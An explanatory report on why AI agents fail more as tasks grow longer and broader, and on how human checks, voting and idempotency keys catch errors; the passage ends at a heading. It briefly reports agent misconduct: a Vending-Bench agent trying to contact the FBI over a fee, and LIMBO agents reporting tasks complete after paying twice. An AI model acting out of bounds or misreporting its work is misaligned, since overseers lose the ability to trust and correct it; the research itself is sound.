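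Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and safety questions. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. The pattern also appeared within single tasks, when the researchers compared the longer half of a model's attempts with the shorter half. Harder questions take longer, but this comparison suggests that difficulty alone does not explain the pattern.

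A larger share of the error in the longer attempts was due to variance, which means they failed less predictably. They did not fail noticeably more often, since accuracy was about the same in the longer and shorter halves. It is also unclear whether length causes the unpredictability, because an agent that has run into unusual trouble will take more steps to get out of it. Simply allowing a model to reason for longer usually reduced incoherence slightly.

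This can be consistent with GPT-5's mostly all-or-nothing results in METR's repeated runs, because a pass-or-fail score doesn't show whether an agent failed the same way each time. An agent that breaks a different part of a program on every run fails consistently but still has high incoherence.

Random errors are easier to remove than systematic ones, because averaging cancels them. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from one of the OpenAI models, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers and bias did not change. They consider averaging impractical for agents that act in the world, since an agent usually cannot undo its actions and try again. Voting on an action before taking it avoids that problem if the agent can compare the options without carrying them out.

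### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues took this approach to an extreme in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Leading models at the time could reliably solve the puzzle with five or six disks, which needs at most 63 moves, but almost always failed with more.

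Their system used a fresh model call for each move, and each call was given only the information required for that move. The system sampled answers until one led every other by k votes, made that move, and passed the new position to the next call. It also discarded badly formatted answers instead of repairing them, because formatting errors often come with reasoning errors. The system made all the moves without an error, using fairly small models that did not reason at length.

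If a single vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to the same rival answer, the chance that the right answer wins is

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

With votes that are right 99% of the time, the required lead makes an enormous difference:

| Required lead (k) | Chance of a wrong move | Chance of 1,048,575 correct moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | practically zero |
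| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 98.9% |
| 5 | 1 in 9.5 billion | 99.99% |

This is consistent with pᴺ. The risk still accumulates at every step, but voting makes the risk per step so small that the total remains negligible after a million steps.

The cost follows from the same formula. To complete s steps with an overall chance of success t, the system needs a lead of about

k ≈ ln(s / ln(1/t)) / ln(p / (1 − p)),

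rounded up, and each step then takes about k/(2p − 1) calls. Total cost therefore grows roughly as s × ln(s), only a little faster than the task itself. For a 90% chance of success with 99% accurate votes, 1,000 steps need a lead of two and about 2,000 calls. The million-step puzzle needs a lead of four and about 4.3 million calls, so a task about a thousand times as long costs about two thousand times as much. If the votes were only 90% accurate, the lead would have to be eight, and the puzzle would take about 10.5 million calls.

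Voting on whole solutions would not work nearly as well. If one call had to make 1,000 moves in a row with 99% accuracy on each, it would take about 23,000 attempts on average to produce one correct vote. Meyerson and colleagues therefore split the task into the smallest possible pieces, so that voting takes place before errors accumulate.

Few tasks can be split like this. Someone has to know the steps in advance, and Meyerson and colleagues take that division as given. Each step must also make sense without the history of the run. A short description of the position is enough in the puzzle, but an agent debugging a large program may need to remember why it rejected an idea three hours earlier. The system also has to detect when two answers agree. Two calls that choose the same disk match exactly, but two good emails to a customer rarely do, so a second model might have to judge whether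 they mean the same thing, and it could be wrong.

Voting also requires the model to choose the right answer more often than any wrong one. If a model chooses correctly only 40% of the time and makes the same wrong choice the other 60%, requiring a lead of four votes cuts its accuracy to 16%. Voting would not have prevented the office agent's error if most copies of the model had also chosen to rename the account. In the 95 failed runs, the most common kind of original error was a wrong decision by an agent that had adequate information (42%). More votes correct such a decision only if the agent would usually decide better.

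Majority voting may also help less when the voters share a history. Sinha and colleagues tried it on their running sums, with a Gemma 3 model, and gained very little. Their voters were samples from one model at the same point in a conversation, so any errors already in that conversation could affect every vote. In the Hanoi system, each voter was given a single position and none of the earlier mistakes.

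## What breadth does to success

Every move in the Towers of Hanoi is the same kind of decision, so a system that can reliably make one move can make a million. Broad tasks require different kinds of decisions. An agent organizing a conference has to book rooms and answer emails, and keep to a budget while doing both. Adding breadth usually lowers the chance of success, but much of the loss comes from having more things to get right. To show that failures multiply, researchers would have to find that the parts of a task make each other harder.

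### Combining subtasks

Suppose an agent succeeds at each of five subtasks 80% of the time, and the whole task needs all five. If the subtasks don't affect each other, the agent completes the whole task 33% of the time (0.8⁵). A fall from 80% to 33% is therefore expected even without any interaction between the subtasks, and only a result below 33% would show that combining them made them harder.

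HORIZON, a benchmark that Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, lengthens tasks in a controlled way. The length of a task is the smallest number of actions an ideal agent would need, such as eight to find and buy wireless headphones for under $200. When the researchers combine s independent tasks, the length becomes

H(s) = H₁ + H₂ + … + Hₛ + ε(s),

where H₁ to Hₛ are the lengths of the separate tasks and ε(s) is the cost of coordinating them. Coordination covers actions that are needed only because the tasks share a run. For example, a robot may have to check that it didn't knock over a cylinder while stacking cubes.

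The formula counts actions, so predicting success requires assuming how often each action succeeds. If every action succeeds 98% of the time, a task of 11 actions succeeds 80% of the time, and five such tasks all succeed 33% of the time. If coordinating them takes ten more actions, that figure drops to 27%. Coordination can thus push success below the rate expected if the tasks were independent, but only slightly, unless it takes many actions or its actions are much more likely to fail than ordinary ones.

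The benchmark has more than 700 tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated pair of robot arms. Wang, Bai and colleagues plotted the success of GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, both now old, against the number of subtasks. Success fell sharply in every domain after a few subtasks were added, almost immediately on websites and later with operating systems and databases.

The robot results, from the shortest tasks to the longest, were:

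| Task level | GPT-5-mini | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (shortest) | 92.6% | 96.3% |
| 2 | 40.7% | 25.9% |
| 3 | 25.9% | 11.1% |
| 4 (longest) | 7.4% | 3.7% |

Independent failures on subtasks cannot plausibly explain these figures. If GPT-5-mini succeeded at 92.6% of subtasks and its failures were independent, a task would need about 12 subtasks to lower its success rate to 41%, and about 34 to lower it to 7%, but the scene contained only three cubes.

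One failed plan shows how combining subtasks can create a new problem. The model sent a robot arm to a cube, gripped it, and then sent the same arm to a second cube while it was still holding the first. Picking up a single cube doesn't test whether the model will release it before reaching for another. The model also had to write its whole plan in advance, so it couldn't see the mistake and correct it. The robot tasks are the best evidence of interaction in HORIZON, but most agents, unlike this model, see the result of each action before choosing the next. The sample was also small, as all the percentages are multiples of 1/27, which suggests 27 runs at each level.

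The web and operating-system results are harder to interpret because the researchers chose tasks that GPT-5-mini had solved in a baseline run, and it might not solve them every time. If its true success rate on each task was 90%, it would complete all five tasks in a group 59% of the time, even if combining them made none of them harder. Assuming a starting rate of 100% would wrongly attribute the whole drop to combining the tasks. Running each chosen task alone several more times would give a fairer baseline.

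Combining subtasks visibly hurt some web runs. In one, the agent had to report the total of a cancelled order and also do something in the video games section of a shop. It found the total, $365.42, and decided to report it after visiting the other section. It then kept moving between pages until it reached the 60-step limit, without reporting the total.

### Do planning and memory failures take over?

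Wang, Bai and colleagues conclude that failures of planning and memory "become dominant" as tasks get longer. Their evidence is 1,995 failed runs, which a language model sorted into seven categories. Planning errors made up 65% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 47% of Claude's. But these shares pool tasks of every length, and the paper breaks them down only by domain, not by number of subtasks, so they cannot show that the mix of failures changed as tasks grew.

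For Claude, even the pooled shares don't support the claim about memory. Running out of memory accounted for 18% of GPT-5-mini's failures but only 2% of Claude's. Adding forgotten instructions and false assumptions brings Claude's share to 7%. Claude failed more often by misjudging its environment (33%) or misunderstanding instructions (17%).

The results support the narrower conclusion that planning errors are common in these tasks. To test for a shift, the researchers would have to report the shares at each level. They would also need more failures on short tasks. Such failures are scarce on websites and operating systems because the researchers chose tasks that GPT-5-mini could already solve.

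### Many instructions at once

Researchers can test for interactions more easily with instructions, because they can add more instructions while keeping the rest of the task the same. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked five models to write a short essay while obeying between 10 and 160 rules. Five rules, such as an exact number of paragraphs, were always present, and each of the others required or banned a word. An essay succeeded only if it obeyed every rule. The study tested a single piece of writing rather than an agent's run, but many agents also work under long lists of rules.

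The table compares the success rates of two of the models against the lowest rates possible if failures on different rules were independent. These minimums are calculated as if every failure with ten rules came from the five word rules among them, so each additional set of five word rules multiplies the success rate by the same factor.

| Rules | Claude Sonnet 5 | Lowest rate under independence | Qwen 27B | Lowest rate under independence |
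|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93.8% | | 58.8% | |
| 20 | 75.0% | 83% | 35.0% | 20% |
| 40 | 23.8% | 64% | 9.4% | 2% |
| 80 | 0% | 38% | 0.6% | 0.03% |

Claude fell far below the independence line, so the rules must have made each other harder to follow, unless the added words were harder than the first ones. Qwen 27B stayed above the line, so its decline could have come entirely from having more rules to break. At 40 rules, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were also well below their lines, while a larger Qwen model was almost exactly on its line. The interaction was therefore clearest in the models that did best with few rules, whose success then fell steeply as rules were added.

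Some of the interaction may come from the essay itself, since a fixed word count leaves less room for each additional required word. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) avoided this by using rules that cannot conflict. Each rule told GPT-4o mini, an old and small model, to replace one word with another in a meaningless text. The model still made more mistakes as the list grew, so a long list can cause errors even if its rules are unrelated. It could handle about 37 rules while getting 95% of the replacements right, and only about half as many when the text was full of words to replace.

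A more direct way to find an interaction is to measure how often a model follows one instruction alone and then alongside others, since the rate would not change if the instructions were independent. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) did this with a limit on the number of characters in each line of a program. When the limit was the only style rule, Gemini 1.5 Pro obeyed it 99% of the time and Claude 3.5 obeyed it 97% of the time. With five other rules present, those rates fell to 20% and 2%, respectively.

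No single growth law describes how performance declines as instructions are added, because the shape of the decline differs between models even on the same task with the same kind of instruction. In IFScale, a test that Kutomanov summarizes, 20 models had to write a business report that included between 10 and 500 specified words. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost perfect up to a certain number of words and then got worse quickly. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined roughly linearly, and GPT-4o declined exponentially. When given 500 words, the best model included 68% of them.

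Part of the problem is that models overlook instructions. Kutomanov also cites a test in which models answered questions about images over a conversation of up to 20 turns, while requirements on how to answer accumulated. Repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised the share that the models met by 22 percentage points. Developers can therefore recover some of the loss without removing any instructions.

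### More information to handle

In one task from *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026), an agent has to find a student's final exams in a course website and in emails, then list them in a spreadsheet. The researchers kept the instructions the same but increased the amount of material by adding courses, announcements and emails. They measured the size of each environment by the number of tokens an agent would need to read, and ran each model 75 times at each size.

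| Tokens to read | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Success that halves every 90,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 72.0% | 96.0% | 94% |
| 16,000 | 70.7% | 84.0% | 88% |
| 32,000 | 60.0% | 84.0% | 78% |
| 64,000 | 52.0% | 65.3% | 61% |
| 96,000 | 44.0% | 45.3% | 48% |
| 128,000 | 38.7% | 34.0% | 37% |
| 256,000 | 21.3% | 14.7% | 14% |

Claude's results stay within six points of the exponential decline shown in the last column, which is the curve that a constant risk per token would produce. GPT-5.2 starts lower but declines more slowly, and its success rate halves about every 140,000 tokens.

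A larger environment contains more exams to find, and a fixed chance of missing each one would produce an exponential decline. The decline here therefore does not show that more information makes each item harder to handle. The last row is also harder to interpret because Claude could read at most 200,000 tokens at once, and the software cut off the oldest text when the material exceeded that limit.

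Eliav separated text length from the amount of work by asking for one fact at a time from an invented encyclopedia. All five models recalled at least 98% of the facts from texts of up to about 64,000 tokens. One of them was Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller relative of the Opus model. Opus had already lost a third of its LOCA-bench tasks at that size. The contrast suggests that Opus failed mainly because it had more to do, not because the text was long. Recall began to fall beyond 64,000 tokens. At the largest size, nominally 512,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 5 recalled between 67% and 87% of the facts, depending on how the text was formatted, while Gemini 3.5 Flash still recalled at least 93%.

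Models can become less accurate when they have more items to track, even if the length of the text doesn't change. In a study by Wang and Sun that Kutomanov describes, models read a stream of updates and then gave the latest value of each item. For texts of the same length, Llama 4 Maverick was right almost every time with two items but less than 5% of the time with 46.

*Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) reports that success dropped noticeably when models had to process more than 200 items in one prompt, and fell below 20% at 2,000 items. A low error rate per item can cause a drop this large. If one wrong item makes the whole answer wrong, an error rate of 0.08% per item is enough to reduce success to 20% at 2,000 items.

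Agents in LOCA-bench also failed by stopping too soon. One fetched the first 100 products from a shop that had more than 200, found none that met its criteria, and concluded that the shop had none. The amount that most models read stopped growing once environments reached about 96,000 tokens, although there was still more to read.

Code can fix this problem, because a loop that fetches every page works as well for 200 products as for 100. When Zeng and colleagues let GPT-5.2 write programs that called its tools, its success rate at 128,000 tokens rose from 39% to 49%. Claude's rose from 34% to 49% with Anthropic's version of the method. How quickly success declines as the amount of information grows therefore depends partly on the software around the model.

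The damage from failures may not grow as fast as their number. The models Eliav tested often declined to answer when the text neared the limit of what they could read. When a question contained a false statement, Claude Sonnet 5 declined 79% of the time at the largest text size and 15% at the smallest. In 5,760 attempts, no model invented a fact that was missing from the text. A refusal still fails the task, but it is usually easier to notice and less harmful than a wrong answer.

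### More tools

Adding tools can lower success, raise it or leave it unchanged. *ToolDreamer* (2025) gave GPT-4.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 the same requests with different numbers of tools, adding irrelevant ones at random. GPT-4.1 performed about equally well with anywhere from 10 to 128 tools, the most that the service providing it accepted. Qwen3 also performed about equally well with up to 50 tools, beyond which the descriptions exceeded its input limit.

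Going from 10 to 128 tools raises the number of possible pairs from 45 to 8,128. If each new pair had added an appreciable risk of failure, GPT-4.1's performance should have fallen steeply.

However, tools chosen at random are easy to ignore. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) cites studies in which accuracy fell as catalogs grew or as developers added similar tools. In one of these studies, catalogs ranged from one tool to 11,100. In GuardianAgentBench, seven tools were enough to lower scores.

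Even one badly matched tool can make models answer fewer questions. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) tested models on questions they could answer from memory, with and without a tool that covered the same subject but was no use for the question. Across the models, 1,056 answers were lost when the tool was available. Adding one sentence about what the tool was for raised the answer rate by up to 46 points, though models then sometimes failed to use the tool when they needed it.

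Having tools to spare can also help. In *InData* (2025), a benchmark for data analysis, large models did better with all 100 tools than with only those used in a known solution. The researchers think the larger models benefited from the flexibility, while smaller ones did better with the short list. In *Eta Given Delta* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex solved 8 of 25 tasks with its full set of tools, 9 without a chat service and a project planner, and 6 without those two and the tool for reading system logs. These differences could be due to chance, but they give no sign that the two extra services did much harm.

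The number of tools an agent has is a poor predictor of how often it will fail. A developer would learn more by removing one tool at a time and rerunning the same tasks.

### Breakdowns without a full context window

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) found no clear link between agents breaking down and their context windows filling up, even though an agent with many duties has a lot to remember. The agents had to run a simulated vending machine for months of simulated time, which involved emailing suppliers, stocking products, setting prices, collecting cash and paying a daily fee of $2.

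Every model broke down in some runs. In one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated an order as delivered when it hadn't arrived, so it could not stock the machine. It declared the business closed, then tried to contact the FBI when the daily fee was still charged. Breakdowns like this did not tend to begin when the context window filled up, so a larger window might not have prevented them.

The evidence is limited because each model had only five runs, and in most of them the agent could see only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history. Once that window was full, each new message pushed out older text. An agent could still have failed much later because it had lost something important, even though it could save information in a notepad and databases.

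Agents did not always break down. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and goods, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a newer, harder version of the benchmark, in which agents run the business for a full year and face dishonest suppliers and delays. In a 2026 contest in which agents ran competing machines for a simulated year, Claude Opus 5 finished with an average balance of $11,182, according to Vending Times in *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). The amounts are not comparable because the rules changed, but newer agents can keep a business with many duties going for longer.

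### Differences between domains

Breadth can also lower success because a broader task is more likely to include something the agent is bad at. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* compared nine benchmarks. The best models had time horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more in software, mathematics and science questions. Their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter when they had to operate a computer through its screen or a web browser. These figures are now out of date, but they show how uneven a single model's abilities can be.

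Suppose an agent has a two-hour horizon for programming and a two-minute horizon for clicking through screens. It gets a task with one hour of programming and four minutes of clicking. If the risk is constant within each kind of work and neither kind makes the other harder, the agent has a 71% chance of getting through the programming and a 25% chance of getting through the clicking, so its chance of completing the task is 18%. The four minutes of clicking reduce its chance of success far more than the hour of programming does.

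A weakness like this may have a simple cause. METR cites a computer-use benchmark whose creators traced 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks. More accurate clicking, or a way to do the same work without a mouse, would then raise success on many broad tasks.

*InfoMosaic-Bench* (2025) reports that accuracy drops when agents must combine information from several domains, and attributes this to the difficulty of choosing and chaining tools. But the multi-domain and single-domain questions are different questions, so the multi-domain ones may be harder for other reasons, or may include a domain in which the agent is weak.

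Domains also differ in how much harder tasks become as they get longer. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested ten open-source models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. It split each task into three to six weighted parts and gave partial credit for the parts an agent completed.

| Domain | Tasks that take people up to 5 minutes | Tasks that take people 2 hours or more |
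|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| Document processing | 0.74 | 0.71 |

Software scores fell by half, while document scores barely changed, possibly because the time a person needs reflects different kinds of difficulty in the two domains. In document work, a person may need hours to merge many files by hand, but an agent can write a short program to do it. In software, a longer task more often means changing several parts of a system that have to work together. Averaging the two domains would give a fall from 0.82 to about 0.58, which understates the change in software and overstates the change in documents.

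Because the scores include partial credit, an agent that always finished the easy parts of a document and never the hardest could score 0.71 without completing a single task. An agent that completed each of a task's four equally weighted parts independently 71% of the time would average the same score but finish the whole task only 25% of the time. The flat scores therefore show that agents did about the same share of the work on long document tasks as on short ones, but not whether they finished as many.

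METR found that length affected success even less for questions about videos. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. METR suspects that answering a question about a longer video doesn't take many more steps. More material lowers success mainly when it adds steps that the agent has to get right.

### Varied paid work

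The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects that clients paid for, and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent succeeded at 2.5% of the projects when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the benchmark in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 succeeded at 41.3%.

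This rise is strong evidence that breadth is not a fixed barrier. The parts of a project could still interact in at least as many ways after those 13 months. If the number of possible interactions alone had stopped agents, better models would have stayed near 2.5%.

Success on broad work can rise quickly for the same reason that small gains in accuracy per step make much longer tasks possible. Suppose a project has ten independent parts that must all be good enough. An agent that completes 2.5% of such projects gets each part right about 69% of the time, and one that completes 41.3% gets each part right about 92% of the time. Cutting the error rate on each part to a little over a quarter of its original level therefore makes an agent about 17 times as likely to complete the project.

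Breadth still limits current agents. Fable 5.2 fell short of the professional standard on 59% of projects, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra fell short on about 79%. But the index doesn't isolate breadth, because freelance projects also differ in length and difficulty. Comparing gains on single-skill projects with gains on multi-skill projects would show whether agents have improved as much at broad work as at narrow work.

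## What changes when people stop checking each step

The Remote Labor Index evaluates finished projects. In ordinary work, a client can also look at a half-finished project and send it back. How many failures this prevents depends on how often the client checks, how many errors they notice, and whether the agent has already done something irreversible, such as emailing the client's customers.

Companies can set the two parts of autonomy separately. Checking the work less often lets more errors survive to the end of a run, while wider permissions let each surviving error do more damage. For example, an agent can draft a contract overnight without a check, and its mistakes will do little harm until somebody signs. But even if an agent asks for approval before every bank transfer, one careless approval could cost thousands of dollars.

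### A scale of autonomy

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, by Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face, sorts agents into five levels by how much of a program's behavior the model controls. The examples below use a hypothetical program that handles a shop's email.

| Level | What the model controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | The program displays the model's summary of an email |
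| Router | Which branch the program follows | The model sorts emails into orders and complaints |
| Tool call | Which function runs, and with what inputs | The model looks up a customer's order |
| Multi-step agent | What to do next and when to stop | The model looks up orders and writes replies until the inbox is empty |
| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which it writes and runs | The model writes and runs its own program to process the inbox |

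The scale leaves out how often a person checks the work. Most coding agents write and run programs, so they fit the table's description of the top level even if a person approves every command. Mitchell and colleagues also give a narrower definition, which limits the top level to agents that can run their own code "beyond predefined constraints". That would exclude an agent confined to one folder. Under either definition, two agents at the same level can get very different amounts of supervision, so the level alone is a poor guide to how many of their errors someone will catch.

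### How much a perfect check saves

The agent in the earlier example gets each step right 99% of the time. If a person checks its work on a 500-step task only at the end, and the agent starts again whenever the result is wrong, it needs on average about 152 attempts, or 76,000 steps, to succeed.

Now suppose the person checks after every ten steps and the agent redoes only the faulty blocks. A block of ten is correct 90.4% of the time, so it takes an average of 1.106 attempts, or about 11.06 steps. The 50 blocks take about 553 steps. In general, an N-step task with a perfect check after every k steps takes N/pᵏ steps on average.

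| Check after every | Steps needed on average | Checks needed on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 505 | 505 |
| 10 steps | 553 | 55 |
| 50 steps | 826 | 17 |
| 100 steps | 1,366 | 14 |
| 500 steps | about 76,000 | 152 |

Checking only at the end takes more checks than checking every ten steps, because the person also has to check all the failed attempts. Checking every ten steps instead of every step cuts the number of checks by about 90% and adds only about 10% to the agent's work. It reduces the person's time by less than 90%, since ten steps take longer to review than one.

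These figures depend on two generous assumptions: the checker notices every error, and the agent can throw away a faulty block without consequences.

### Checks that miss some errors

Suppose the checker catches 80% of faulty blocks and never rejects a good one. Out of 1,000 blocks, about 904 are correct and 96 are faulty. The checker sends back 77 of the faulty blocks and accepts the other 19, so 97.9% of the accepted blocks are correct. Redone blocks have the same odds. The success rate is then 81% for a 100-step task, which needs ten correct blocks, and 35% for a 500-step task, which needs 50.

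| Share of faulty blocks caught | Success at 100 steps | Success at 500 steps | Length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37% | 0.7% | 69 steps |
| 50% | 60% | 8% | 135 steps |
| 80% | 81% | 35% | 331 steps |
| 90% | 90% | 59% | about 660 steps |
| 99% | 99% | 95% | about 6,600 steps |

The success rate still decays exponentially in every row, but more slowly. Catching 80% of faulty blocks helps about as much as reducing errors by 80%. An agent's own recovery from errors has a similar effect.

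Making each check more reliable helps far more than checking more often. On the 500-step task, checking every step instead of every ten, with the same 80% catch rate, raises success only from 35% to 36%. Still checking every ten steps but catching 90% of faulty blocks raises it from 35% to 59%. A company that wants safer agents may therefore gain more by giving reviewers time and good tests than by asking them to approve more actions.

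The model is still too optimistic because it assumes that every faulty block is equally easy to catch. If the agent keeps making one kind of mistake that the checker never recognizes, more checks of the same sort won't catch it.

### What people notice

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people catch errors in work that appears finished. Its 36 participants, most of whom rated their Python skills as intermediate, each used a coding agent on six short programming tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic tests did not detect. The instructions warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

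Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects for which the researchers had results, or 39%. When they handed in code that was still wrong, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases, so their confidence was a poor guide to whether the code was correct.

Participants did more than run the required tests in 65 of the 71 tasks, but often their extra checks could not have exposed the defect. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example did not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should then have been zero. Participants produced evidence of the defect in 35 tasks, but in five of those they did not realize what it meant.

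The 39% catch rate doesn't generalize to all human reviewers. Participants fixed 8% of the defects in one task and 75% in another. Beginners fixed 17% and advanced programmers 57%, but those groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The rate rose from 28% in the first half of the study to 51% in the second, after participants had seen which of their solutions had failed. At least one participant put in less effort because the tasks felt unimportant, and people may treat their own work differently.

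With a reviewer who caught only 39% of all faulty blocks, the 500-step task would succeed less than 5% of the time. But the reviewers in this study saw only defects that the tests had missed. Suppose tests catch 90% of faulty blocks and a person catches 39% of the rest. Together they catch about 94%, which raises success at 500 steps from 59% to 73%. So a human reviewer can be worthwhile even if they miss most subtle errors, as long as something else catches the obvious ones.

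Reviewers may also become less attentive when the agent does well. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If it holds up, better agents could make reviewers worse at catching defects, because reviewers would see more correct work between failures.

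Wang and colleagues give another reason to doubt that a human check at the end is enough. They used an AI model to assess which controls could have caught the errors in their 95 failed runs. In its assessment, human review could have caught the errors in 31 runs, and an independent judge that read the evidence the agents had ignored could have caught them in 70. These are the model's opinions about past runs, since nobody reran the agents with either control in place.

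One study compared two business agents whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39% of one agent's work and 30% of the other's. Two agents with nearly equal benchmark scores can therefore need different amounts of checking.

### How far agents go between checks

In 2025, most companies let their agents run for only a small number of steps between checks. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed people responsible for 86 agents in use or in pilot projects. Of the 60 who answered a question about steps, 68% said their agent ran at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% said fewer than five.

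Interviews with 20 teams suggest that they deliberately limited what their agents could do. Reliability was the teams' main difficulty, and these limits were one way they dealt with it. One agent investigated faults in live software and wrote reports for engineers, but could not change the software itself. In 16 of the 20 cases, developers had fixed the main sequence of tasks in advance.

The survey ended in October 2025, and models have improved a lot since. Many respondents also came from the researchers' own networks. Pan and colleagues warn against treating the figures as estimates of how common each practice is. The figures are better evidence of how careful teams got acceptable reliability from the models of that time.

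People can check an agent often without watching it work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) found that developers did little real-time monitoring. They mostly reviewed results afterwards, though they also set limits beforehand and planned the work with the agent.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports usage data on the length of Claude Code's turns, meaning how long the coding agent works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Half of the turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% lasted over 45 minutes by early January 2026, up from under 25 minutes about three months earlier, and then became somewhat shorter. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) reports an average of around ten actions per instruction, and more than a hundred for some instructions.

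Users approve individual actions less often as they gain experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they had switched from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary.

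That is a reasonable reading, but the number of interruptions doesn't show how many errors users missed. Users may interrupt more just because they no longer stop bad actions in advance. Even people who are busy checking can miss most defects, as the participants in the programming study did.

People also check less on complex tasks, which have more steps that can go wrong. When customers' agents acted through Anthropic's API, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex tasks. Claude made these classifications from single actions, so they miss any review that happened later. Still, the gap makes sense, because approving each action becomes tedious when there are hundreds.

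### Actions that nobody can take back

A check can prevent damage only if it happens beforehand. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that people "in the loop" have no meaningful control if they arrive after the consequential change or see the wrong evidence. If an agent spends 99 steps editing a letter and one step sending it, a careful check just before the last step can protect the recipient from all the earlier errors. After the letter is sent, a check can reveal errors to apologize for but can't keep them from reaching the recipient.

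Irreversible actions seem to be rare. Anthropic had Claude classify about a million actions, and it marked 0.8% of them, or roughly 8,000, as irreversible. Some of these may have taken place in simulations. In principle, a company could have a person approve only the irreversible actions. But the software would first have to recognize them, and an ordinary action can become irreversible by accident.

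A lost confirmation is the clearest example. Suppose an agent asks a bank to make a payment, and the bank makes it, but the connection fails before the reply arrives. The agent sees only an error, which it could also see if the request had never reached the bank. It may pay twice if it tries again, or leave the bill unpaid if it gives up.

Dissanayake and colleagues studied mistakes in code, which a programmer can correct later. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) studied mistakes like the double payment. Agents sent emails, charged customers and published posts in LIMBO, a simulated set of services. Li interfered with the connections and counted how often an action happened more than once, across 25,930 runs with nine recent models.

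The best models rarely repeated an action by mistake when they could look up what had happened. When told to do everything exactly once, they duplicated an action in only 0.5% of the runs in which a confirmation got lost, compared with 18% for weaker models. But the best models duplicated the action in 56% of runs when the original request was still on its way, and in 74% when the network delivered a request twice.

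Li proves that checking the records before retrying cannot rule out a duplicate when requests can be delayed. Suppose the agent finds no payment on record. If the network lost the request, the agent has to send it again to finish the task. If the request is merely slow, sending it again creates a second payment. The agent cannot tell these cases apart until the slow request arrives, so an agent that always finishes the task in the first case will pay twice in the second if the delay is long enough. Waiting helps only if somebody knows the longest possible delay. A person approving the retry would face the same problem if they saw only the same records.

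The remedy is to change the service so that it accepts idempotency keys, which are unique labels that the agent attaches to its requests. A service that has already carried out a request with a given key ignores any repeat. When every service in LIMBO accepted keys, the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left out the key on the first attempt or changed it on the second.

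*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of runs that were identical except that one lost a confirmation. Two small Llama models completed 83.5% of the undisturbed runs. When the undisturbed run succeeded, the matching run with the lost confirmation succeeded only 46.7% of the time. A benchmark in which every connection works would have missed this weakness.

One tested method automatically repeated any call that returned an error, which caused duplicates in 53% of runs. Whether duplicates occurred depended almost entirely on the service. In five kinds of task with no protection against repeats, all 400 runs produced a duplicate, while a database that refused to make the same change twice had none. A better model would not have prevented these duplicates, because the retry rule resent the calls without involving the model.

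Both benchmarks create faults on purpose, so their rates apply only when a fault occurs. If one payment in 10,000 loses its confirmation and half of those lead to a duplicate, an agent that makes 1,000 payments a day will pay somebody twice about every 20 days. The agent might not tell the company about the duplicate. In 90% of the LIMBO runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

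### Approval from the wrong person

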